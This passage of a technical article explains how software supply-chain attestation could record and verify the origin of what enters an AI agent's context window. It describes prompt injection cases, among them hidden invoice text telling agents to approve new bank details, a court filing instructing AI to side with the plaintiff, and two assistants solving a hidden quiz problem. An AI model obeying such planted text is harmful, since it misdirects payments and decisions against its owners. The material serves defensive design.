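# Recording and verifying the origin of what enters an AI agent's context window with software supply-chain attestation

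## Software supply-chain attestation and the contents of an agent's context window

Software supply-chain attestation is the practice of publishing signed statements about a program so that people who install it can check its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was produced. In each statement, called an attestation, a named signer vouches for a claim about an identified piece of data or an event. The practice developed around packages, the ready-made components programmers use to build most software, because an attacker who compromises one popular package reaches everyone who installs it.

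AI agents also depend on material from elsewhere. An agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, for instance to search the web, read files or send mail. The software around the model, called the harness, runs those tools and assembles the context window, which is everything the model receives for one call. A context item is one separately identifiable piece of the context window, such as a document passage or a tool's output. Several designs from 2026, most of them drafts or prototypes, apply supply-chain attestation to context items so that an agent's owner could record and verify where the agent's instructions and information came from.

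### A payment that nobody can trace

In a hypothetical case, a company's agent reads incoming mail, saves invoices to a shared folder and prepares payments. One invoice contains a line of invisible text telling any AI that processes it to treat the supplier's new bank details as approved. A week later, a second agent reads the file and changes the details. When the company discovers the loss, the payment log contains only a file name and a time. Someone has since overwritten the file with a corrected copy, the mail system has deleted the original message, and the harness kept the model's answers but not the text the model read. The company can show that it paid, but not which document led to the payment, who sent it, or whether the file now in the folder is the one the agent read.

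Prompt injection means placing text in content an agent reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It works because a model receives "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (word fragments), as Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection*. Nothing in the sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are only material to read.

The elements of this case occur in real attacks. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received fake invoices for around $88,000, with forged reply chains and a discount about to expire. The emails also contained an instruction for email agents, written in white one-pixel text and encoded in special characters. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino,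 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found similar text on websites that tried to make agents send cryptocurrency.

Agents sometimes act on hidden text in a document. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports a test in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answer sheets for an algebra quiz. One version of the quiz PDF contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway.

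SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) describes an August 2026 case in which a plaintiff hid commands in a court filing, in white 3-point type, telling any AI that read it to side with him. Unlike the invoice in the shared folder, the filing had a known filer, so the judge was able to revoke his electronic filing privileges.

### Digests, signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

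A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used digest function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The digest is the same length whether the input is five letters or a whole disk, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. If the company had kept the digest of the invoice its agent read, it could at least have checked whether the file in the folder was the same one. Programmers already use digests this way in "lockfiles", which pin the exact packages a project installs. But *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a pinned digest shows only that the bytes have not changed since someone pinned them, not that they were the right bytes.

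A digital signature links a digest to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. If a supplier signs an invoice and a thief then changes one digit of the account number, the digest changes and the check against the public key fails. A successful check shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the invoice is honest or that the supplier was the one who signed it.

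Hash chains protect the order of records. Suppose a log has three entries: "read invoice", "changed bank details", "paid". Writing H for the digest function and + for joining text end to end, the log computes

d₁ = H(entry 1), d₂ = H(entry 2 + d₁), d₃ = H(entry 3 + d₂).

Editing the first entry changes d₁, and therefore d₂ and d₃, so anyone who recorded d₃ beforehand can detect the edit. But whoever controls the log can recompute the entire chain after an edit, so the protection depends on someone else holding a recent digest.

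A Merkle tree does a similar job for large collections and keeps the proofs short. Take four entries with digests a, b, c and d. Hashing a and b together gives one digest, hashing c and d gives another, and hashing those two gives the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the log's operator supplies d and the digest of a and b. The checker computes c from the entry, works up to the root and compares the result with the known root. For a million entries, the proof needs about 20 digests. Transparency logs, which are shared append-only logs that let outsiders detect altered or removed entries, commonly use Merkle trees.

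### What the four frameworks do

in-toto supplies a common format for attestations. Its central object is the Statement, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines as a binding between a subject and a claim. The subject is one or more digests, with optional names. The predicate type identifies what kind of claim follows (how someone built the file, say, or the result of a vulnerability scan), and the predicate holds the details. A Statement usually travels in a DSSE envelope (the letters stand for Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which DevGuard, a software-security project, compares to an envelope around a letter: the outer layer handles the signatures and ignores the contents. In outline:

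```
DSSE envelope
  payload type:  application/vnd.in-toto+json
  payload:       Statement
                   subject:         invoice.pdf, sha256: 7b1e...
                   predicate type:  [identifier for the kind of claim]
                   predicate:       [the claim itself]
  signatures:    [one or more]
```

Subjects are matched purely by digest, regardless of content type, so an invoice can be a subject just as a program can. The format alone does not determine what anyone should claim about the invoice.

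in-toto also covers whole processes. A project owner signs a "layout" that lists the steps of production, the keys allowed to perform each step, and rules for what may pass from one step to the next. Each step then produces a signed "link" with the digests of its inputs and outputs. Nesbitt applies this to the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool, where a maintainer slipped malicious files into the release archive that were absent from the public source code. A layout requiring the archive's inputs to match the tagged source would have failed at that point.

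SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") grades how far a provenance statement can be trusted, based on how the build produced it, and recommends the in-toto format. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, where one build cannot influence another and the build steps cannot reach the signing key. A separate track for source code runs from ordinary version control at Level 1 to review by two trusted people at Level 4. SLSA added that track in version 1.2, released on 24 November 2025 and still the current version. Two more tracks remain drafts. According to SLSA's list of current work, the dependency track would have a platform sign a record of each outside component it takes in and the checks it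 applied.

By design, the levels do not measure the quality of the code or the honesty of its producer, and a package's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. According to the specification, if it did, every project would have to wait for all its direct and indirect dependencies to reach a level before reaching that level itself.

Traditionally, a software signer guards one private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign as the owner. With Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, the signer's software instead makes a new key pair for each signature. It sends the public key to a certificate authority called Fulcio, along with a token from an existing identity provider, which can represent a person's email account or an automated build job. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity and is valid for ten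 minutes. After signing, the software discards the private key, and a transparency log called Rekor stores the digest, signature and certificate. To verify, a user's software checks the signature, the certificate's signature, the entry in Rekor, and whether the certificate names the identity the user expected. The identity check is important because a stranger can also obtain a valid signature. Sigstore also accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, which matters in the case below.

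A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, much like the ingredient label on food, mainly so that users can look for known vulnerabilities and check licenses. SLSA's documentation extends the analogy by comparing its own rules to the food-handling standards that make a label credible. An SBOM describes what is in the product in more detail than build provenance describes how it was built.

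Package registries already use attestations, but unevenly. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, introduced provenance in April 2023 and since July 2025 has generated it by default for projects that publish through its "trusted publishing" system, according to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026). PyPI, the Python registry, made attestations generally available in November 2024, but by default they record who uploaded a file, not how it was built.

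### One compromised release

On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious package versions under the name of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) reconstructed the attack in an analysis of what its framework could and could not have done. The attacker proposed a code change from an outside copy of the project, and a misconfigured automatic job ran that code with the project's privileges. The code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release job later loaded. The planted code then read the release job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

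The signatures were valid. So was the provenance, which correctly named the repository, the release workflow and the build platform.

| Tool | What a check could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digest in a lockfile | A file differs from the version a project had already pinned | A new version was malicious from the start |
| Sigstore signature and log | TanStack's release workflow signed the file, and when | The attacker had taken the workflow's token |
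| SLSA provenance in an in-toto Statement | The expected repository, workflow and builder produced the package | Planted code was running inside the build |
| SBOM | The package's components and, if detailed enough, one new file | The new file was malware |

The SBOM row is an inference from Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, which reports that the malicious versions contained an added file, router_init.js. An SBOM that listed only packages could have omitted that file.

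Several news reports said that the packages carried Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA corrected this, explaining that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that Level 3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache. A Level 3 platform would therefore have blocked this route, but it would not have fixed the misconfigured job that let the attacker in. Two checks outside the attestations could also have helped. Both release runs failed, yet packages still appeared, so an alert for packages published during failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Where a build is reproducible, an independent party who repeated it on clean machines would have got files that differed from the published ones.

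Stronger isolation also has limits, because it doesn't stop a platform from building malicious source code. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported that in June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to push malicious code past review, and that the company's own pipeline turned it into at least 32 packages with valid provenance. The platform correctly built the code it received, so the relevant defense is controls on the source code rather than a harder build platform.

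A missing provenance record can be more informative than one that is present. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account for axios, another widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions directly to npm. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared the registry records. The last legitimate version had a record showing that it came from the project's automated workflow, but the malicious version 1.14.1 did not. The malicious version also added a dependency called plain-crypto-js that none of the axios code used. An SBOM would have listed that dependency. The evidence was public as soon as the version was published, but npm did not require provenance, and checking it was optional, as VentureBeat noted. The packages stayed up for about three hours.

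A valid attestation can help rule out an impostor who lacks access to the real pipeline, but it does much less against an attacker inside that pipeline. Similarly, a genuine record that a passage in an agent's context window came from the company wiki is useful, but it doesn't protect the agent if someone has edited the wiki.

### What enters a context window

A package usually reaches its user as one file from one publisher. The input to a single model call is a mixture, and its parts come from different people under very different degrees of control:

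- **System prompt.** The standing instructions that the agent's developer or operator writes.
- **User request.** What the person using the agent asks for, with any files they attach.
- **Skills.** Packaged instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts, which the harness loads when they seem relevant. Many come from third parties.
- **Tool definitions.** The name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it takes. Many arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The harness asks an MCP server what tools it offers and places their descriptions in the context, so an outsider's prose can be in front of the model before any tool has run.
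- **Retrieved passages.** In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits documents into passages, searches them for those that best fit the question, and inserts the results into the context. The model often sees a paragraph without the document around it.
- **Tool outputs.** Web pages, emails, database rows, error messages and whatever else a tool returns.
- **Memory.** Notes from earlier sessions that the harness stores and later puts back.
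- **Messages from other agents.** Requests, reports and results, which may themselves rest on material the receiving agent never sees.
- **The model's own earlier output.** Previous replies and tool calls, and often a summary that replaces older parts of a long conversation.

The same content can pass through several of these categories. The hidden line in the invoice first reached the mail agent as a tool output. If the agent had written "supplier's new bank details approved" in its notes, it would have read that back the next day as memory. The note would have been in the agent's own words, so its digest would not have matched anything the attacker had sent.

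## How far a model call resembles a software build

A software build turns source code and outside components into a package. A model call turns text from several people into an answer or an action, such as a request to pay a supplier. This resemblance makes SLSA's provenance format an obvious candidate for recording what an agent acted on. The format is meant to let people who receive a package check that the platform built it as they expected, and to let others rebuild it. For a model call, checking is partly achievable, but reproducing the result mostly isn't.

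### Mapping provenance onto a model call

The middle column of this table follows SLSA's definitions. The right-hand column is one possible translation, which SLSA has not adopted.

| Provenance field | In a software build | In a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The finished package | The model's answer, or the tool call it requests |
| Build type | A template that explains how to read the other fields | A published description of how the harness assembles the context and calls the model |
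| External parameters | Values that an outside user sets, such as the repository and branch | The user's request |
| Internal parameters | Values that the platform sets | Model settings, such as how much randomness to allow |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact source version and the components the build fetched | The context items |
| Builder | The build platform, including its hardware and staff | The harness and the model provider |
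| Run metadata | An identifier, start time and finish time | The same, for one call |
| Byproducts | Logs and other files that may help an investigation | The full assembled context and the harness's logs |

For the payment in the invoice case, a completed record might look like this:

```
subject:                payment-request.json, sha256: 91c4...
build type:             [identifier for "one call by the accounts harness"]
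external parameters:    request: "Prepare this week's payments"
internal parameters:    model name and version, randomness setting
resolved dependencies:  system prompt, sha256: 3ad0...
                        invoice.pdf, sha256: 7b1e...
                        text extracted from invoice.pdf, sha256: c05a...
                        supplier's bank details, sha256: e812...
builder:                [identifier for the accounts harness]
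byproducts:             full assembled context, sha256: 44f9...
```

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so the provenance must list them and a verifier must compare them with expected values. Internal parameters don't need this check, because anyone who accepts the provenance already trusts the platform. A system prompt could be an internal parameter if the harness's operator writes it, or an external one if customers can edit it. In either case, its digest would go in the dependency list, where SLSA recommends keeping digests of input files.

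Comparing a record with expected values works well for packages because a package's repository and release workflow may stay the same for years. A user's request is different every time, so a checker would have no list of approved requests to compare it with. The checker could still compare the more stable parts of the record, such as the harness version, the system prompt's digest and the available tools.

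The builder row is harder because it often covers two organizations. The harness selects the text and the model provider generates the output, frequently on another company's computers. The provider can't tell where the text came from, and the harness has no access to what happens inside the provider's service. SLSA describes a similar problem, in which a developer's machine works out the build settings and sends only the result to the build server. One of its solutions is to treat that preparation as a separate "build" with its own provenance, although it warns that this can be difficult to secure on an untrusted workstation. By the same logic, an agent's owner would want one attestation for how the harness assembled the context and another for how the provider produced the output. Many coding agents assemble their context on such workstations, so the first attestation could be difficult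 to secure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent chooses many of its inputs as it goes. It reads an email, decides to open the attachment, then looks up the supplier. SLSA allows for some of this in builds. If a build script downloads a second script, which in turn downloads an archive, both downloads should appear in the dependency list. But SLSA's standard for the completeness of that list is only "best effort", even at Build Level 3. Recording each model call separately makes the task easier, because the context is complete by the time the harness sends the call. An investigator still couldn't tell from the record of a single call why the agent opened the attachment. That depends on an earlier call, so the investigator would need the whole series of records and the links between them.

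SLSA's dependency list also has no order, while a model may treat the same sentence differently depending on what comes before it. An implementer could record each item's position in an extra field, which SLSA permits on the condition that ignoring the field should not turn a refusal into an approval. A position number could meet that condition, but a field that marks an item as "untrusted" would not, because a checker that didn't recognize the field would accept the item. Marking the items that somebody has approved and refusing the rest would be safer.

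Some inputs to a model call exist only for seconds. For a package, recording an address and a digest is usually enough, because the registry keeps the file. A search page or a database query may return something different a minute later, and nobody can recover the original text from its digest. SLSA's format has an optional field for the content itself, but someone has to decide whether to save it, along with any personal or confidential data it contains.

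Model calls also can't be verified reliably by repeating them elsewhere and comparing the results, which is one of the better ways to catch a dishonest or compromised builder of software. The TODO Group, a community of corporate open-source offices, pointed out in July 2026 that running the same prompt twice may produce different outputs. A mismatch on a second run therefore proves very little. The group instead proposes verifying whether the output has changed since the model produced it, which checks the organization ran, and who approved the result.

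A more serious problem is that a model call barely separates data from instructions. SLSA distinguishes the external parameters that an outsider uses to direct a build from the dependencies the build consumes. Software already blurs this distinction, since the files planted in TanStack's cache ran as code. In the model call, the invoice belongs among the dependencies, but its hidden sentence acted as a user's request. Build Level 3 requires the external parameters to be complete, meaning that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. Taken literally, this would force a harness to list every email, web page and tool description as an external parameter, and a checker would need an expectation for each, which is impossible for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

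The harness that writes the record may be compromised. SLSA's format doesn't protect against this, because it relies on the builder's identity to establish that the provenance is accurate. A harness and its tools often run on the same machine under the same user account, so a malicious tool might be able to read the signing key or change the context after the harness has computed the digests.

An agent's memory can also carry text from a low-risk task into a high-risk one, much as a build cache can carry files between jobs. According to SLSA, files from an outsider's proposed change reached TanStack's release job this way, because GitHub's build service shares cached files between jobs that different events trigger. SLSA's format normally leaves a build's exchanges with its cache out of the provenance, but anything from the cache that influences the definition of the build should go in the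 dependency list. Memory influences nearly every call that loads it, so a harness should list it as well.

### Five things a buyer or auditor might want to know

"Verified context" could refer to any of five properties, and a signature supports some of them much better than others.

A signature works best for showing that bytes are unchanged, but choosing which bytes to sign is still difficult. When the source is a PDF, the model usually reads text that software has extracted from it, including any hidden text, so the example above has separate digests for the file and the extracted text.

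A signature can support a claim about where something came from, but only as far as the signer could know. If an agent's harness signs a note that an invoice arrived by email from the supplier's address, the checker learns only what the harness observed. The harness would sign the same note if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox and sent the invoice.

For a complete record, the relevant document is a context record, meaning a signed list of every context item in one model call, with order, digests and origins. The signature shows that the signer presented this list, but not that the signer left nothing out. A second witness would help. Suppose the harness joins n items, including any formatting between them, into the context

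X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ,

and the model provider signs H(X), the digest of what it received. An auditor who has the saved items can join them in the listed order and compute the digest again. If the harness left the third item off its list, the result won't match. The check depends on a provider that is willing to sign what it receives, and on somebody having kept the text of each item and not just its digest. It also wouldn't reveal text that the provider itself added later.

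Signatures don't show that content is true, but they can make the author of a false statement easier to identify. Someone can then hold that person responsible, as the judge did with the plaintiff who hid commands in a court filing.

A signature also cannot show that an item influenced the model's action. A context record could prove that the hidden line was in the context when the model requested the payment. But the model might have requested the same payment without that line, because the user had asked for the payment or because another document contained the same bank details. Testing this requires experiments, such as running the call again with the line removed. Records are more useful for ruling out influence. If a complete set of records shows that a document, and everything derived from it, was absent from every call that led to the payment, the document cannot have influenced the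 model through its context.

### Two proposals to extend SLSA

In 2026, developers brought two proposals for agents to SLSA's public issue tracker on GitHub. The author of issue 1594, razashariff, in *Proposal*, suggested four levels for deployed agents:

- **Agent L0:** the agent comes from an unknown source and has no provenance.
- **Agent L1:** somebody has signed the agent's code and computed digests of its MCP tool definitions.
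- **Agent L2:** an automated build service produced the agent with signed provenance, and the deployment accepts only tools with known SHA-256 digests.
- **Agent L3:** the build was isolated, and the code, tools, model and configuration all have SLSA Level 3 provenance. The agent also has a cryptographic identity tied to its build attestation.

These levels would help a buyer worried about a tampered agent or a swapped tool. They don't cover what the agent reads once it is running, so an Agent L3 system could process the doctored invoice and keep its rating. The top level also conflicts with SLSA's decision to keep a package's level independent of its dependencies. A company that rents a model over the internet could reach Agent L3 only if the provider supplied Level 3 provenance for the model.

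SLSA's guiding principles also call a new track "a last resort" and suggest that one may be justified when it addresses threats unrelated to those in another track. Prompt injection might qualify, but most of what razashariff lists is tampering with code and configuration, which is close to what the existing tracks address.

Issue 1606 came from the developers of protect-mcp, a program that produces a signed receipt for each tool call an agent makes, attesting that the call took place and including digests of its input and output. The developers argued that when an agent installs packages, compiles code and runs tests, the chain of receipts amounts to build provenance, and they asked whether SLSA should recognize agent hosts (the programs that run agents) as build platforms. In their example, the host allows the agent to install, build and test a package but refuses to let it publish without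 a person's approval. The refusal also produces a receipt, which ordinary build provenance has no place to record.

According to the proposal, such receipts can already reach Levels 1 and 2, and locking the signing key in a hardware chip would raise them to Level 3. Both claims seem overstated. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform, and an agent host on a developer's laptop isn't one. A hardware chip can stop a thief from copying the key, but a compromised host could still use the chip to sign false receipts. Level 3 also requires isolation between builds. A smaller problem is that the proposed mapping uses several field names from version 0.2 of the provenance format, which version 1.0 replaced.

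The absence of agent hosts from builder registries, a concern raised in the proposal, may matter less than it seems, because SLSA's format lets each consumer decide which pairs of signer and builder to accept. A company could accept its own agent host today, but giving outsiders a reason to accept it is harder. A receipt for a tool call omits whatever the model read before choosing that call. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), the draft standard for these receipts, deliberately excludes prompts and raw request data to limit disclosure, so an investigator couldn't rebuild a context window from the receipts alone.

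The most concrete response in the discussion came from the GitHub user arewm, who asked who makes each claim. In April 2026 arewm drafted "agent-commit", a SLSA build type for code changes that agents produce. It records the model, the tools, the sandbox rules and any delegation to other agents. It also records network, file and process activity that monitoring software observed from the operating system, so part of the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

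arewm objected to placing tool-call receipts inside the builder's signed statement, because the receipts come from "a different identity". A revision by tomjwxf (2026), in *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, followed arewm's suggestion. The builder's provenance lists only the address and digest of the receipts, and a separate supervisor program signs the receipts with a key that the agent's process cannot access. A companion text, *docs(decision-receipt): add SLSA Provenance composition via ResourceDescriptor*, explains how to check the pair. The checker verifies the provenance against the builder's identity, fetches the receipts and compares their digest, verifies them against the supervisor's identity, and confirms that both concern the same subject. An attacker who obtained only the builder's key could not forge the supervisor's receipts, though one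 who controlled the whole machine might defeat both.

arewm published version 0.3 of agent-commit by 20 April 2026, on a personal site and not as part of SLSA. SLSA's project board marks issue 1594 as done. According to SLSA's *Contributing* guide, proposals should stay open until resolved, so the label may mean that the discussion has finished, but it does not mean adoption. SLSA's current version, 1.2, predates both proposals and has no agent levels, and its provenance format has no special builder type for agents.

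The TODO Group identified similar gaps from the perspective of companies that accept code written with AI. It says that SBOMs, SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore may not fully capture whether AI produced or changed a file, which model or agent took part, which instructions guided it, how much human review took place, and who was responsible. One idea it discussed is an "AI bill of materials" to supplement the existing records, although its scope and terminology remain undecided. The group's list includes instructions but not the documents and tool outputs that an agent reads, which were the source of the attack in the invoice case.

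OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that the group saw demonstrated in June 2026, tries to fill some of these gaps. It turns a request into a specification with automated checks, has AI write the code, and signs provenance only if the code passes. A set number of people must then approve the change, and their approvals become part of the evidence. An accounts agent could use the same approach by checking each payment against bank details that a person had confirmed by phone. That check would be useful even if nobody could explain why the model proposed the payment.

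### Decisions to make before building anything

Saving the full context of every model call is expensive and creates a large store of private data, so an agent's owner needs to decide which actions justify it. For the invoice company, payments and changes to bank details are obvious candidates. But the trouble began earlier, when the mail agent saved an attachment to a shared folder, which looked like routine filing. The list should therefore also include writing to any place that another agent reads, such as a memory store.

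The owner also has to decide which adversary to plan for. If the adversary is a stranger who can only send text, records signed by an uncompromised harness are enough to trace an attack, though not to prevent it. If a tool might be malicious, the signing key has to be somewhere the tool cannot reach. If the harness might be compromised, the evidence needs a second source, such as a supervisor program on another machine or the model provider. An administrator who wants to hide a mistake may control the harness, the keys and the log, so somebody outside the administrator's control must hold recent digests before any dispute starts.

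How much of this is worth building depends on who must be convinced. SLSA calls use within a single organization the easiest case, because trust doesn't have to extend beyond it. The invoice company's security team may be satisfied with signed records that a separate department stores. A customer who buys an agent from a vendor has less reason to accept the vendor's word, and for software SLSA suggests writing the requirements into the contract or having an outside auditor certify compliance. A bank or an insurer in a dispute over the lost payment may want to verify the evidence without the company's help, and would need both the saved content and public keys it can trace to their owners.

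In all of these cases, somebody has to examine the harness before its signatures mean much. SLSA recommends concentrating this effort on a small number of shared platforms, so that an engineer studies each platform once and software then checks its signatures automatically. A company where every team writes its own harness would have to examine each one.

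## Signing the instructions, skills and tool definitions an agent is given

Some context items exist before an agent begins a task: its system prompt, its skills, its tool definitions and, in multi-agent systems, an "agent card" that describes its abilities and address to other agents. Existing signing tools fit these items better than anything else in the context window because they are files or short structured texts, have an owner, and may stay the same for weeks. The owner can approve an exact version in advance, and the harness can check what it loads against that version.

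Tampering with one of these items can also do more damage than tampering with a document. The doctored invoice could mislead only the agents that read it, but the same sentence in the description of the company's payment tool would reach the model in every call that offered the tool.

### From version control to the context window

An owner can protect such an item in six steps:

1. Keep it in version control, so that every change has an author and a reviewer.
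2. Fix its byte form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
3. Compute the digest of those bytes.
4. Have the release pipeline, the automated job that publishes approved changes, sign the digest.
5. List the item, its digest and its signer in a bill of materials.
6. Check the digest and the signer each time the harness loads the item.

*How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends managing skills with the controls that teams already use for code: a shared Git repository, named owners, a review and a short security checklist for each change, and installation only from a specific commit, tag or digest. A commit is a saved version of a repository, with an identifier that Git computes from its contents. A tag is a weaker choice because the repository's owner can move it to another commit.

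Fixing the byte form takes more care than it might seem. Tool definitions travel as JSON, a text format for structured data that allows many spellings of the same content. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, points out that a JavaScript program writes the number 1.0 as 1 while a Python program writes 1.0, which gives two digests for one definition. Several designs therefore use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and prescribes one way to write numbers. A tool of the invoice company might look like this:

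```
{"description":"Change a supplier's bank details","inputSchema":
{"properties":{"account":{"type":"string"},"supplier":{"type":"string"}},
"required":["supplier","account"],"type":"object"},"name":"update_bank_details"}
```

(The real form has no line breaks.) The scheme does not alter the characters in the description, so adding an invisible character changes the digest even though a reviewer would see no difference on screen.

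A skill is a folder, so its owner can compute a digest for each file and then one for the sorted list of file names and digests. Many harnesses insert the date or a customer's name into the system prompt for each call, so the digest of the finished text can change between calls. The owner can instead sign the template and have the harness record the inserted values as separate items. Treating the finished text as signed would be a mistake, since a customer could register under a name that contains instructions.

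The signature should also cover the kind of item, or an attacker might present a validly signed document of one kind as another. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft written around a command-line program called Assay, does this with the same encoding that DSSE envelopes use. The signer puts a type name and its length in front of the definition before signing:

```
DSSEv1 35 application/vnd.assay.tool+json;v=1 [length] [definition]
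```

One example in the draft gives the length of the type name as 38, but the name is 35 bytes long. An implementer who copied the wrong length would produce signatures that correct software rejects.

To check a definition, the software removes the signature field, rebuilds the byte form, recomputes the digest, verifies the signature and looks up the key in a list the company maintains. It reports a missing signature, an unknown key and an invalid signature as three different errors. That is useful because an unknown key may only mean that a supplier has replaced its key, while an invalid signature means that the content or the signature has changed.

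The harness should run this check at installation and again on the bytes it is about to place in the context. Another program on the same machine could edit a skill after installation, and an MCP server can send a different description the next time the harness requests its tools.

### Pins, local keys and Sigstore

| Method | What a successful check shows | What an update requires | Main weakness |
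|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | The bytes match what the company approved | A new approval each time | No evidence of who made the item |
| Local key | Somebody with a trusted key signed the bytes | A new signature from the publisher | A thief can copy the key and sign until the company stops trusting it |
| Sigstore | The expected person or automated job signed the bytes, and a log recorded it | A new signature from the same identity | An attacker who controls the account or job can get valid signatures |

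A pin needs no help from the publisher, so it is the only one of the three that a company can apply today to any skill it finds on the internet. But a person must then review every update, and a hurried reviewer may approve changes without reading them. Signatures let updates through automatically, including malicious ones from a compromised publisher. For third-party items, it therefore makes sense to use the signature to decide whether an update deserves a review and the pin to decide what runs.

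To sign its own prompts and tools, the company mostly has to choose between a local key and Sigstore. A local key works without a network connection, but somebody has to protect it, replace it and distribute the public key. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation), said on the foundation's podcast that it recommends Sigstore, but that its model-signing tool also accepts traditional keys because many organizations haven't adopted Sigstore. Sigstore depends on the security of its own services, and Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that let an attacker with a single stolen token gain permanent signing access.

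Both kinds of signature stay valid when the signed text becomes outdated. Suppose the company finds that an ambiguous description leads its agent to pay invoices twice, and signs a corrected one. An attacker who can alter traffic from the tool server could send the old description with its old signature. *Tool Signing Specification v1* doesn't protect against this, and it leaves the signing date out of the signed data, so the attacker could change the date too. Pinning the digest of the corrected description stops the attack.

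The draft also doesn't require the signed definition to name the server that offers the tool, so anyone could copy a respected tool's name, description and signature and use them for a tool that runs different code.

### Designs for tool definitions and agent cards

Sharif's MCPS, short for "MCP Secure", closes that second gap. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. A tool's author signs the tool's name, description, input format and the web origin it belongs to. The client also stores a digest for each pair of server and tool name, so it can detect a changed description even when the new one has a valid signature.

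MCPS has five trust levels, from L0 (no verification) to L4. Message signing begins at L1, but tool signatures are mandatory only from L3, so two parties at L2 could sign every message and still exchange unsigned tool descriptions. A self-issued credential is not enough to reach L1, and L4 requires an authority to have audited the agent's security. Sharif also states that a malicious operator can sign its own poisoned descriptions.

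Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies Sigstore to agent cards. An attacker who replaces a card could redirect work to another agent or add poisoned tool definitions. In this design, an automated GitHub job signs the card through Sigstore and attaches SLSA provenance with the source repository, commit and workflow. Rossoctl, Red Hat's open-source software for managing agents on a cluster of machines, then runs the usual Sigstore checks, with that repository and workflow as the expected identity. A separate check at run time confirms that the card matches the program presenting it, because an impostor could present a genuine card.

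Teams can start in an audit mode, which records failures without blocking anything. With audit mode off, Rossoctl refuses to activate a card whose signature fails, but it still accepts cards with no Sigstore signature so that older agents keep working. That is reasonable during a migration, but it means an attacker who can replace a signed card can avoid the check by using an unsigned one. The Assay draft has the same gap by default, because unsigned tools pass unless the company's policy forbids them. A company can close the gap with a list of items that must have a signature, stored where the attacker can't edit it. Red Hat describes the Rossoctl work as still in development and doesn't include it in a supported product.

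The OpenSSF plans to sign a broader range of items with its model-signing library. The library treats an AI model as a folder of files, so according to Maruseac it could also sign skills, agent cards and AGENTS.md files (standing instructions for coding agents) with almost no change beyond the predicate that identifies the kind of item. The next version should combine an item's attestations in one file. An early proposal put each attestation on its own line, but somebody could then delete an unfavorable one unnoticed.

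*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifest" to mean the record of a single tool request, not a tool description. Each manifest contains what the user asked for, the details the system added (such as the model, tool and permitted scope) and a timestamp. The software checks these against a policy and signs the manifest if every rule passes. It verifies the manifest again just before the tool runs, adds it to a Merkle-tree log, and exports evidence for auditors.

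Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models and up to 50,000 manifests. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small edge devices, which is fast enough for nearly any agent, and total processing time grew almost in proportion to the number of manifests. The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and forbidden requests. That rate is less impressive, because these checks ought to be exact and as many as 13 in a thousand bad requests could still pass.

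They also bound the probability of a successful attack on a manifest:

P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

Here λ and κ are the strengths, in bits, of the signature and the digest function, T is how long a manifest stays valid, and ε is the timing error from clocks and network delays. At 128 bits the outer terms are negligible. With an error of one second and a validity of one minute, the middle term is about 1.7%. This term shrinks as T grows, but a longer validity period also gives an attacker more time to reuse a captured request, so the formula is a poor guide to choosing T.

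In the invoice case, this system would have received a fresh, well-formed request to change the supplier's details and signed it unless a policy rule covered bank details specifically. The system protects a request on its way from the harness to the tool, and Jamshidi and colleagues exclude a compromised harness from their analysis.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

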